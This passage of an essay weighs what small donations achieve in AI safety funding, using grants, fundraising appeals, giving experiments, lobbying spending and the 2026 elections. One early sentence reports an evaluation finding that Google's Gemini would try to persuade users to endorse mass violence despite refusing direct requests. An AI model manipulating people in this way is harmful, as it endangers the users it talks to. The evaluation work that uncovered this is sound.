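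Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five larger grants, worth about $1.16 million in total:

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office |
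| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to protect Britain's AI safety bodies |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of AI test results |

Founders Pledge cites impressive results from FAR.AI and EvalEval. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company reduced Gemini's rate of compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. EvalEval developed a standard format for recording test results, which the US government's centre for testing AI models adopted.

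But both achievements came before the grants, so the grants can't have caused them. They are good reasons to expect useful work from FAR.AI and EvalEval, just as past experience predicted success among the people Sempere studied. To find out whether the new money worked, a donor could check in a year whether the AI Office uses the manipulation tests and whether officials consult the dashboard.

### Appeals to the public

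Organisations that ask the public for money often publish a target and a running total, which makes it easier to see how much small donors contribute. The average gift varies enormously:

| Appeal | Target | Donated | Donors | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure, for 2026 | $2 million | $1.46 million on one platform | 69 | $21,100 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6 million | $1.80 million | About 350 | $5,150 |
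| PauseAI US, for advocacy software | $10,000 | $6,375 | 9 | $710 |

Appeals to the public can therefore depend heavily on people who give far more than $10,000. The clearest example is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus. If 60 of its 69 supporters on the platform had given $1,000 each, the other nine would have had to give about $155,000 each to reach the total it raised there.

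Lightcone needs individual donors because large funders have withdrawn. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants to Lightcone worth $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for part of its work. Lightcone says several of its former funders now give less or nothing because of political or institutional constraints, not because they think its work has become less useful. If this is right, those funders have few grants left to reduce when someone else gives.

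Lightcone Infrastructure said it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026 and could carry on as usual with about $2 million. The count on its donation platform for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reached $1,458,355, about $58,000 above the lower figure, which is equivalent to 58 donations of $1,000. The real margin was probably wider, because Lightcone also took donations in other ways and would have kept going on firm promises of later money.

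The threat of closure also does not necessarily make a small gift more valuable. If a donor thought the total was equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 million and $3 million, a $1,000 gift would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking the total past $1.4 million. If a year of Lightcone's work is worth the $2 million it costs, that chance is worth $1,000, the same as the gift. The gift would be worth more if closing meant losing something hard to rebuild, such as the campus or the forum's community.

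An organisation that misses its fundraising target can sometimes make up the shortfall later. A year earlier, Lightcone had asked for $3 million and raised only a little over $2 million by the end of the campaign. It considered borrowing against a property next to its campus, at a poor interest rate. But more donations arrived later, bringing the year's total to about $3.1 million, almost exactly what it spent.

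The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used LessWrong, and his $3,000 gift to that earlier campaign was more like paying a fair share for the site than looking for the best use of the money. That reason for giving doesn't depend on whether $3,000 changes the outcome. He tried to choose an amount that would fund the site reasonably well if all its users followed a similar rule. He thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed would probably do less good than some other donations.

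What Lightcone's donors got for their money is also debatable. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about how advanced AI might develop. The project cost about $750,000, and about five million people visited the site in 2025, or roughly 6,700 visitors per $1,000. Lightcone claims about 30% of the credit, while the team that wrote the scenario puts Lightcone's share closer to 15%. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, guesses that the attention did good but says this is far from obvious. A donor who thinks the scenario frightened people needlessly, or made AI companies race harder, could conclude that the attention did harm.

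For MIRI, small donors may have mattered less than the campaign suggested. In January 2026, MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in donations, which left it a little under $2.8 million short of its target even with the match. The anonymous donor's offer of $2.9 million is so close to that shortfall that the donor probably chose the amount to cover it. If so, each extra $1,000 given in December may only have reduced the anonymous donor's gift by $1,000.

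Small donors could still have influenced that gift in another way, because a wealthy donor who sees 350 people support an organisation, 195 of them for the first time, may be more willing to help it finish. The two explanations have opposite implications, and only the anonymous donor knows which is closer to the truth. The $1.8 million from the appeal was about 11% of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the campaign and the two large gifts that followed it. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, and the large gifts are the main reason it didn't have to.

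Some matching offers were more generous than others. In early 2026, a $1,000 gift to AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, brought in another $1,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided the remaining $50,000 of matching money had not run out. The same gift to Lightcone brought in $125. The fund designed these offers to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on a few funders.

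Small donors played a bigger role at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. It raised $100,000 through Manifund, more than a third of what it needed for 2025. Its founder, Holly Elmore, wrote that donations from individuals and a grant to her personally gave her enough time to start applying for large grants. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) later recorded a $200,000 grant.

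This order of events fits Elmore's account that early supporters keep a group going until a foundation notices it. If she is right, someone who gave $1,000 of the $100,000 could claim a small part of the credit for the $200,000 too. But she was asking for support when she wrote this, and the institute might have funded her anyway. Groups that raised $100,000 from individuals and never won a foundation grant are also much less likely to write about it.

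Stipends for volunteers are smaller still. PauseAI, the international group, asked for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, so €2,100 would support one person for a year. PauseAI says that a stipend turns someone with a few spare hours at weekends into someone who can lead a local chapter. In much of western Europe, €175 is only a day or two of professional pay, so the claim depends on volunteers doing most of the work unpaid. Committed campaigners may do that, but some of them would presumably have done it without the stipend.

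### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI safety projects. Its collapse is therefore something like a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes how much money is available and people can see what happens next.

In February 2022 FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, announced that it would let independent grantmakers spend budgets at their own discretion (leopold and Beckstead, 2022, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*). Other funders were also growing. The Long-Term Future Fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 (EA Funds, 2021, *May 2021*), but paid out nearly nine times as much in the 16 months from January 2022. The manager who recommended the grant to Lone Pine Games, which dates from this period, recalled that there was so much money, partly from FTX, that it was extremely hard to find good ways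 to spend it.

After the collapse, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar. Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would not have met the new bar. By mid-2023 the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the bar. It was spending about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $992,871 left.

Lightcone deferred a $1 million interest payment on its campus for a year, so when the payment came due it had to ask the public for as much as $3 million. Habryka thought a very large number of good projects could no longer pay people as much as before. He considered cutting the fund's stipends, whose target was about 30% less than a grantee could earn in industry, but worried this would drive good people away.

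Nobody replaced the lost money quickly. Open Philanthropy helped by pledging to give the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 that small donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. But in November 2023, a year after the collapse, Parikh was still describing promising projects that the fund couldn't afford.

The experiment is imperfect. Applications to the fund rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, so it would have had to become more selective even with the same income. The scandal also changed how outsiders saw the movement. Zhang thought that links to effective altruism had gone from a mild advantage to a moderate liability for one grantee's policy work, although the grantee disagreed. Most people who gave up on AI safety when their funding disappeared are missing from these records because they stopped applying.

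Even so, the episode shows how much the value of a small donation can change in a few years. In early 2022, an extra $1,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for projects that its managers soon regretted funding or would no longer have funded. In mid-2023, $1,000 brought in another $2,000 from Open Philanthropy and could help fund grants that the managers had already approved. Bergal expected the fund's standards to depend more on individual donations than they had before. By 2025, an extra $1,000 may have gone unspent.

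As with any match, the value of the 2023 offer depended on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with its money. If the alternative use would have done 40% as much good, a $1,000 gift was worth $2,200.

Large funders are expanding so fast that, for much of the field, 2026 looks more like early 2022 than mid-2023. A donor considering a pooled fund can find out which of those periods the fund's own position resembles by asking how many months of grants its current money would cover and how many approved projects it can't yet afford.

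## Experiments on giving and political persuasion

MIRI's records can't show whether its 350 small donors encouraged the anonymous donor to give or only saved that donor money. Researchers can test this kind of effect by choosing at random which people hear about earlier gifts. Most of these experiments involved other charitable causes, so a donor has to judge how well the results apply to AI safety.

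### Seed money

In late 1999 the University of Central Florida was raising money for a new environmental policy centre, and List and Lucking-Reiley turned the appeal into an experiment, reported in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002). They wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They split the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy one $3,000 computer. The letters differed in how much of the price the university already had (the seed money) and in whether donors would get a refund if the appeal fell short.

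| Seed money for each computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| $1,000 | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| $2,000 | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

In a university fundraising experiment, more households gave, and they gave larger amounts, when the university already had more of the money it was seeking. Each extra dollar of seed money brought in about 79 cents in donations. At that rate, a $1,000 gift to an AI safety group would attract another $790.

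A typical small gift probably attracts much less. List and Lucking-Reiley thought it more promising that seed money works by reassuring people about the quality of the charity than by convincing them that the appeal will reach its target. Seed money worked about equally well on people who would get a refund if the appeal fell short, and they had little reason to worry about the target. A large grant from Coefficient Giving could reassure people about the quality of an AI safety group. A gift of $1,000 from an unknown donor could hardly do so, though a long list of small donors might.

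The size of the appeal also matters. A $1,000 gift would have been a tenth of what PauseAI US wanted for its software, and other donors might have noticed it. The same gift would have been less than 0.02% of MIRI's $6 million target. List and Lucking-Reiley also expected donations to fall once seed money covered nearly the whole cost, because people would see little need to give. Epoch AI may already have this problem, since 96% of its listed donations came from one funder.

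The cause also affects how much people give. Two weeks earlier, List and Lucking-Reiley had written to another 3,000 people from the same mailing list for a charity that sends veterans to college. They offered $2,400 in prizes and raised only $188. The university's appeal did far better, but it still cost over $1,000 more than it raised, which is normal when a charity writes to strangers. An AI safety group could easily lose more, since many recipients would never have heard of its work.

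Even the 79 cents may not be a gain for the field. The experiment recorded gifts to the university but not what the same households gave elsewhere. If a MIRI supporter's gift persuades someone to give to MIRI instead of PauseAI, the total given to AI safety stays the same.

### Matching offers

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on matching donations. In August 2005 a liberal American civil liberties group wrote to 50,083 people who had given to it before. A third got an ordinary letter. The others learned that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave.

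Ordinary letters raised an average of 81 cents each. Letters offering to match donations raised 97 cents, or 19% more, not counting the match paid by a fellow member. The share of people who gave rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. Offering $3 for each dollar donated worked no better than offering $1.

The estimated 19% increase in money raised per letter is uncertain, with a margin of error from about zero to 39%. The evidence that matching led more people to give is stronger. The increase came entirely from states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where matching raised 55% more per letter. It had no effect in the other states. Karlan and List tested several explanations for this difference and none accounted for it, so it is hard to guess which group AI safety donors would resemble.

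*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 26 experimental papers on matches and rebates. A one-for-one match and a 50% rebate both halve the price of getting a dollar to a charity. On average, halving the price raised what donors themselves gave by about 25%. The increase falls to about 14% after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. Results also vary so much between experiments that a new one could plausibly find that halving the price reduces what donors give.

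The headline figure in the same meta-analysis is that halving the price of giving raises the total charities receive, including the sponsor's money, by about 87%. A one-for-one match would double this total even if it had no effect on donors. For a donor, the headline figure is relevant only if the sponsor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on something less useful.

### When the sponsor would have given anyway

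In Karlan and List's experiment, the sponsors had agreed to pay only if other people gave. Many fundraisers don't explain whether this is true of their own offers, and it makes a big difference. Suppose a charity sends 10,000 letters and gets the same results as the civil liberties group did with its one-for-one match:

| | Donors give | Sponsor gives | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match, and the sponsor gives nothing | $8,130 | $0 | $8,130 |
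| No match, but the sponsor gives anyway | $8,130 | $9,370 | $17,500 |
| One-for-one match | $9,370 | $9,370 | $18,740 |

The match brings the charity an extra $10,610 if the sponsor would otherwise have given nothing, but only $1,240 if the sponsor would have given $9,370 anyway. All of that $1,240 comes from donors who may believe they are doubling their gifts.

A charity's appeal letter can be identical whether the matching money depends on donations or will arrive anyway. The charity therefore has a financial reason to present guaranteed money as a match, and donors can't easily tell. The simplest check is to ask what happens to any matching money left at the end. If the charity gets it regardless, a donor's $1,000 adds $1,000, whatever the advertised ratio. If the sponsor keeps it, the match is real until the fund runs out. A $25,000 fund that pays $3 for each dollar runs out after about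 $8,300 in donations.

Charities may not need misleading offers to raise money. A sponsor who intends to give anyway can announce the gift as seed money. Karlan and List describe an experiment in which Daniel Rondeau and List tested seed money and a one-for-one match on 3,000 Sierra Club supporters. Announcing seed money worked well and the match worked less well, although the estimates were too imprecise for firm conclusions. AI safety groups have even more reason to be candid, because their donors often know the main funders and discuss them in public.

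A match can also change when people give. Karlan and List report that Stephan Meier offered to match part of what Zurich students gave to charity. The larger match made students more likely to give at the time, but over the longer run the students offered a match gave less than the others. An AI safety group that relies on a match every December could be bringing forward gifts it would have received in March.

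### Whether grants drive other donors away

Seed money seems to attract donors, but there is also evidence that grants can reduce donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 charities and estimated that each extra dollar in grants lowered private donations by about 75 cents. The study was observational, so the charities that won grants may have differed from others in ways that also affected their donations.

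Andreoni and Payne found that at least 70% of the fall came from charities doing less fundraising once they had the grant, and only a small part came from donors losing interest. MIRI's experience in 2026 fits this, because two large gifts spared it much of the fundraising it had planned. Small donors may give MIRI less because nobody asks them, but MIRI's staff can spend the time on something else.

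Better data from Canada show a similar pattern. Andreoni and Payne, in *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, followed over 6,000 charities for up to 15 years and found that government grants left individuals' gifts largely unchanged. Private funding fell partly because fundraising events brought in less, and partly because other charities gave less to the groups that had won grants. The drop in giving by other charities is the closest parallel in this research to a foundation cutting its own grant because someone else has donated, though here the other funder is a government rather than a person with $1,000. People who gave directly gave slightly more, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality.

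Other studies disagree about the size of the effect, and even its direction. The meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* found that about two thirds of earlier estimates linked more government money to lower donations. *Crowding out in context*, a slide deck about this research, reports that a dollar of government money lowered donations by 64 cents on average in experiments, while donations were about 6 cents higher in the other studies. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out overall.

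The gap probably arises because people in experiments learn about the government money just before they decide what to give, whereas most donors know little about a charity's grants. *Impact of Government Funding on Donations to Arts Organizations* showed 562 people online a description of an invented arts organisation. Those who read that it had government funding gave $35 on average, while those who didn't gave $47.

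Small donors to AI safety may react more like the people in these experiments, because many of them read forums where users argue about who funds whom. A $68 million renewal for Epoch AI is a good reason for a well-informed donor to give elsewhere, but a $1,000 gift is very unlikely to put other donors off in the same way. Large funders might respond to a gift that small, but the experiments don't cover them.

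### Meetings with members of Congress

Politicians often meet their donors, but this is weak evidence that money buys access, because people tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. All of these members had given to political campaigns, but the organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that they were donors.

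According to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog, 2.4% of offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available when they thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5% when they knew the visitors were donors. The difference is large, but it depends on very few meetings, since 2.4% would be fewer than five offices even if the group had included all 191.

The visitors weren't famous or especially rich. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman call them "run of-the-mill people" and point out that none of them mentioned huge gifts to political groups. This result is encouraging for someone who gives a few hundred dollars of hard money and then asks for a meeting about AI. It doesn't help someone who gives to METR or Redwood, because donating to a charity doesn't make them a campaign donor.

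Getting a meeting also doesn't secure a legislator's vote. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, which uses records of lobbying for foreign clients, argues that access has little value in itself but lets a group influence how legislators draft and amend a bill. Access could be more useful than usual on AI, where the details are technical and few offices have an expert. But a nervous constituent with half an hour and no specific request may achieve very little, and AI companies can get meetings too.

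### Emails and phone calls to legislators

Daniel Bergan, a researcher at Michigan State University, has measured how contact from constituents affects legislators' votes. He told MSUToday (2023) that he worked with coalitions that asked citizens to contact their state legislators. In New Hampshire, constituents sent emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces, and legislators who received them became more likely to support the bills on critical votes. In a Michigan experiment, constituents phoned instead. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators who got at least one call were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The legislator's party and the safety of their seat made no difference.

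If supporters of an AI bill called 50 legislators and the Michigan result held, the bill would gain about six votes on average. Those votes would change the outcome only if the vote was close, for example if the bill was otherwise going to lose by three. A small donor could help pay an organiser to find callers, although a donor who lives in one of those legislators' districts can also call for free.

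Several things could make the effect smaller for AI. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that recommends contacting legislators, notes that both experiments took place in state legislatures and that members of Congress get more mail. Legislators already understood what a smoking ban was, so a short email could show them where voters stood. With an AI bill, they may also need to learn what it does. Email has also become easier to produce, and an office that gets 2,000 nearly identical messages has less reason to think each sender cares much. The Michigan result may be less affected because it came from phone calls.

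### Persuading voters

In 2018 Kalla and Broockman published a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, and added nine experiments of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months before an election, but the effect faded.

Most voters in a general election can rely on party labels, so a leaflet adds little. Kalla and Broockman found effects in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance. A small donor backing a candidate who favours AI regulation therefore has more reason to expect results in a primary than in a general election. The estimate of zero effect in general elections applies only to persuasion, and campaigns can still win votes by getting existing supporters to turn out.

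### Messages about AI risk

Two recent studies tested messages about AI itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. In the later survey, 96% of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

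These are big changes, but the study had no comparison group. Attendees who had just heard the speaker may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, and those who disliked the event may have skipped the second survey. The audience was also unusual, since its median of 50% is far above the 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in the survey Jones cites. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more, which is encouraging for groups trying to reach the public, though most of the public would never choose to attend a talk on human extinction.

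People who work on AI changed their opinions much less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short readings on safety and asked for their opinions before and after. The experts mostly liked the readings, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

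Both studies measured people's opinions straight after a talk or a reading. If opinions about AI fade as quickly as opinions about candidates, much of the 20-point rise at Harvard could have disappeared within weeks. A group seeking donations for more of these events could make a much stronger case by inviting people at random from a waiting list, then asking everyone on the list a few months later whether they had given money, contacted a legislator or applied for a job in the field.

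## Donations to lobbying groups and election campaigns

In 2026 some people in effective altruism argued that individual donors should switch from research charities to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups. They said research charities had plenty of money, while groups pressing Congress for AI laws had very little.

Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, assumed in the argument to be the largest 501(c)(4) in AI safety, spent $310,000. Redwood Research, FAR.AI and MATS, all 501(c)(3) charities, had each received at least $30 million in grants.

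According to this argument, the gap exists because of the rules that large funders work under. A private foundation can support a 501(c)(4) only for charitable purposes and has to monitor how the group spends the money. Most donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes don't support these groups at all. Coefficient Giving can pay for some advocacy, but it has a reputation to protect and is wary of politically charged campaigns. Someone giving $1,000 from their bank account has none of these constraints, and their gift is less likely to displace a foundation's money.

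The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, closed in 2025. People who followed its work blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy and the group itself for hiring mistakes.

### Checking the lobbying figures

The industry figure of $105 million is about right, but it includes lobbying on other subjects, such as tax and competition, and nobody can say exactly how much of it concerned AI. Other counts also suggest a very large effort. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025, not counting what technology companies spent on their own lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Truthout reports that they represented 774 organisations.

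The $310,000 figure is a much less useful measure of spending by safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a 501(c)(4) that wants more AI regulation, disclosed $230,000 of lobbying expenses for July to September 2024 alone. The lobbying tracker Legis1 puts its total since April 2024 at $2.81 million. If that covers about two years, the group spends roughly $1.4 million a year, more than four times as much as the group said to spend the most. On that estimate, the industry outspends the largest safety group by about 75 to 1, rather than 340 to 1.

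Large funders haven't entirely ignored lobbying for rules on AI. Coefficient Giving has given $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which does this work, though some donors may not count it as a safety group because it also works on subjects such as consumer protection. Legis1 also found two lobbying reports of $110,000 each from Coefficient Giving's own political arm for the second quarter of 2026. Neither report listed a subject.

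Another wrong figure in the argument was that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient Giving had listed for 2025 were for policy. That count came from searching for the word "policy" and missed several grants of over $1 million. Those grants seem to have gone to 501(c)(3)s, so the mistake doesn't affect the claim about lobbying groups.

Even at 75 to 1, the comparison doesn't measure what another $1,000 would achieve. At the rate Americans for Responsible Innovation was spending in 2024, $1,000 paid for a little over two working hours of its lobbying. One of its lobbyists had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. Two hours with someone like that could be useful to an office that is undecided about a bill, but would be of little use if the office had already decided.

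The effect of a donation also depends on what the group is lobbying for. Passing a federal law takes both chambers of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so opponents have many chances to stop it. This helps the industry block new safety laws, but it also helps safety groups when the industry wants Congress to override state AI laws, which Congress refused to do twice in 2025. A small lobbying budget probably achieves more by defending the laws of New York and California than by trying to pass a national one.

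### Which groups can use a small gift

Donors can support advocacy through 501(c)(3) charities as well as 501(c)(4)s. MIRI and PauseAI US are both 501(c)(3)s, and most of their work is trying to change what politicians and the public think. The law counts this as lobbying only if it concerns particular legislation. Charities can also do some lobbying. Under one option in the tax code, a charity with a $1 million budget can spend up to $175,000 a year on it. Legis1 lists Palisade Research, a 501(c)(3), among the organisations lobbying on AI.

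Some 501(c)(4)-style campaign groups do not accept small donations. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. The Secure AI Project, by contrast, has said it especially wants individuals to donate, whatever the amount, because their donations would show that it has broad support.

Political groups also have far more money than they did when donors began making this argument. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules, had more than $50 million in cash in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A $1,000 gift would have been less than a fifty-thousandth of that. But $20 million had come from Anthropic, which had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence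 elections* revealed.

Someone who gives to a 501(c)(4) for lobbying may also be paying for election advertisements. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to a super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. The super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, was spending heavily on one congressional primary in New York. Donors who care whether they are funding lobbying or election advertisements may want to ask the group how it will spend their money before giving.

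The case for moving money to a lobbying group is strongest when the group is small, has named the person it would hire, and isn't already supported by Coefficient Giving or the AI companies' staff. The case is much weaker for 501(c)(4)s in general.

### What the lost tax deduction costs

Gifts to campaigns, like gifts to 501(c)(4)s, aren't tax-deductible. In the original argument's example, a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to charity, and the deduction saves them $341,250 in tax. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, the same as giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4).

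Small donors save much less in tax. Most Americans take the standard deduction, a fixed amount, instead of itemising (listing) their actual expenses. Since the start of 2026, they can also deduct cash gifts to charities, up to $1,000 for a single person or $2,000 for a married couple. People who itemise can deduct more, but only the part of their yearly giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income.

The table covers federal tax for a single person who makes no other charitable gifts. The last column shows how much more good a dollar must do at the 501(c)(4) to make up for the lost deduction.

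| Donor | Gift to a charity | Tax saved | Real cost | 501(c)(4) must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 income, standard deduction | $1,000 | $220 | $780 | 1.28 times as much |
| $100,000 income, itemises | $1,000 | $110 | $890 | 1.12 times |
| $200,000 income, standard deduction | $10,000 | $240 | $9,760 | 1.02 times |
| $200,000 income, itemises | $10,000 | $2,160 | $7,840 | 1.28 times |
| $5 million income, itemises | $1 million | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 times |

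For a donor of modest means, a 501(c)(4) has to achieve at most about 30% more per dollar than a tax-deductible charity to be the better choice. Estimates of what a dollar achieves in AI safety differ by far more than that, so tax should rarely decide where to give. Often it makes no difference at all. Someone who takes the standard deduction and already gives $1,000 a year to a food bank has used up the allowance, so their next $1,000 costs the same wherever it goes.

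Shares that have risen in value are a partial exception. A donor who gives them to a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4) avoids the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold them. Giving shares to a campaign doesn't have this advantage.

### Why candidates need many donors

A super PAC can accept $10 million from one person, but it can't coordinate its advertisements with the candidate it supports. Hard money goes directly to the campaign, which can use it for staff, rallies or its own message. A dollar of hard money also buys more advertising, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election but can charge super PACs more.

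One person can currently give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The primary and the general election count separately, so the total limit is $7,000.

A campaign that wants to spend $1 million of hard money on a primary needs at least 286 donors, or 1,000 if they give $1,000 each. A rich backer can't exceed the donation limit to make up for a shortage of donors, though they can pay a super PAC to run advertisements. The limit therefore favours causes with several hundred committed supporters who can each afford to give a few thousand dollars. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the influence of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, to this advantage.

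People who worry about AI are well placed to do the same. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and half of the donors had given at least $6,500. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000.

One of Transformer's readers objected that AI super PACs had spent $25 million by then, so hard money would have to be at least 20 times as effective per dollar to have as much influence. The objection is right about total influence, but a donor with $1,000 only needs to know whether the money would do more in a campaign's account than elsewhere.

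### Alex Bores's campaign

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on companies developing the most advanced AI. In October 2025 he announced a run for Congress in Manhattan. Scott Wiener, who wrote a similar law in California, announced his own campaign the same week. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, Eric Neyman (2025) called them the two biggest legislative champions for AI safety in the country and asked readers to support both.

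Bores's Democratic primary became the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, spent millions attacking him. These are the main sums:

| Source | Purpose | Amount |
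|---|---|---|
| Pro-safety super PACs | Supporting Bores | $19.3 million |
| Leading the Future | Opposing Bores | $8.2 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | Supporting Micah Lasher | $10 million |
| Anthropic employees, by the end of March | Hard money for Bores | $186,000 |
| OpenAI employees | Hard money for Bores | $86,000 |

The first two figures come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, the third from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and the last from Mission Local. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a different figure for Bores, $15 million, but counts only spending by Public First, the network that includes Public First Action. A super PAC set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen probably accounts for some of the difference. It had spent nearly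 $2 million on Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June by 35.0% to 39.1%. The loss can't simply be attributed to AI industry money, because Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. With Bloomberg's money included, outside spending on the two sides was almost equal. Lasher also had an advantage that donations couldn't provide, the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

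A hypothetical example shows what another $1,000 might have done in a race like this. Suppose 80,000 people vote, and a donor thinks every result between a 10-point defeat and a 10-point win is equally likely. That range covers 16,000 votes, so each extra vote has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of deciding the race. If the campaign can win one vote for every $200, $1,000 brings in five votes and has about a 1 in 3,200 chance of changing who wins. At that rate, it would cost $3.2 million on average to elect a candidate who would otherwise have lost.

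The answer depends heavily on the cost of gaining a vote. If each vote costs $1,000 instead of $200, electing the candidate costs $16 million. The higher figure may be more accurate for June 2026, when outside groups had already spent about $37 million and most voters must have seen plenty of advertisements. A donation in October 2025 could have done more, because it helped the campaign hire its first staff when the campaign had few other sources of money.

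The value of a win depends on the opponent. If Bores had won, AI safety would have gained only the difference between having him in Congress and having Lasher, another Democrat from the same legislature. A donation can achieve more by supporting a candidate who favours AI regulation against one who opposes it, provided the race is close.

Bores warned that the attack advertisements would deter other lawmakers, Newsday reported. If a politician who regulates AI can expect $8 million of hostile advertising, helping one win might encourage many others. But the advertisements also hurt the group behind them. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and another large donor later distanced himself from the group. Bores's supporters may therefore have achieved something even though he lost, but nobody knows whether hard money contributed.

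### The November 2026 elections

Wiener won his seat in California, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican incumbent. Both had support from Public First, which says it spent more than $63 million on the elections. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided.

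These success rates are almost useless for comparing the two groups, because a group can reach 100% by supporting only candidates in safe seats. Leading the Future supported many such candidates, who would have won without it. Public First's lower rate may partly reflect harder races, where money is more likely to change the result.

Competitive races are more informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side favoured by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Most of the money spent on losing sides came from the cryptocurrency industry, including more than $64 million in one Ohio Senate race, so the results are mainly evidence about whether large sums can win elections, not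 about AI.

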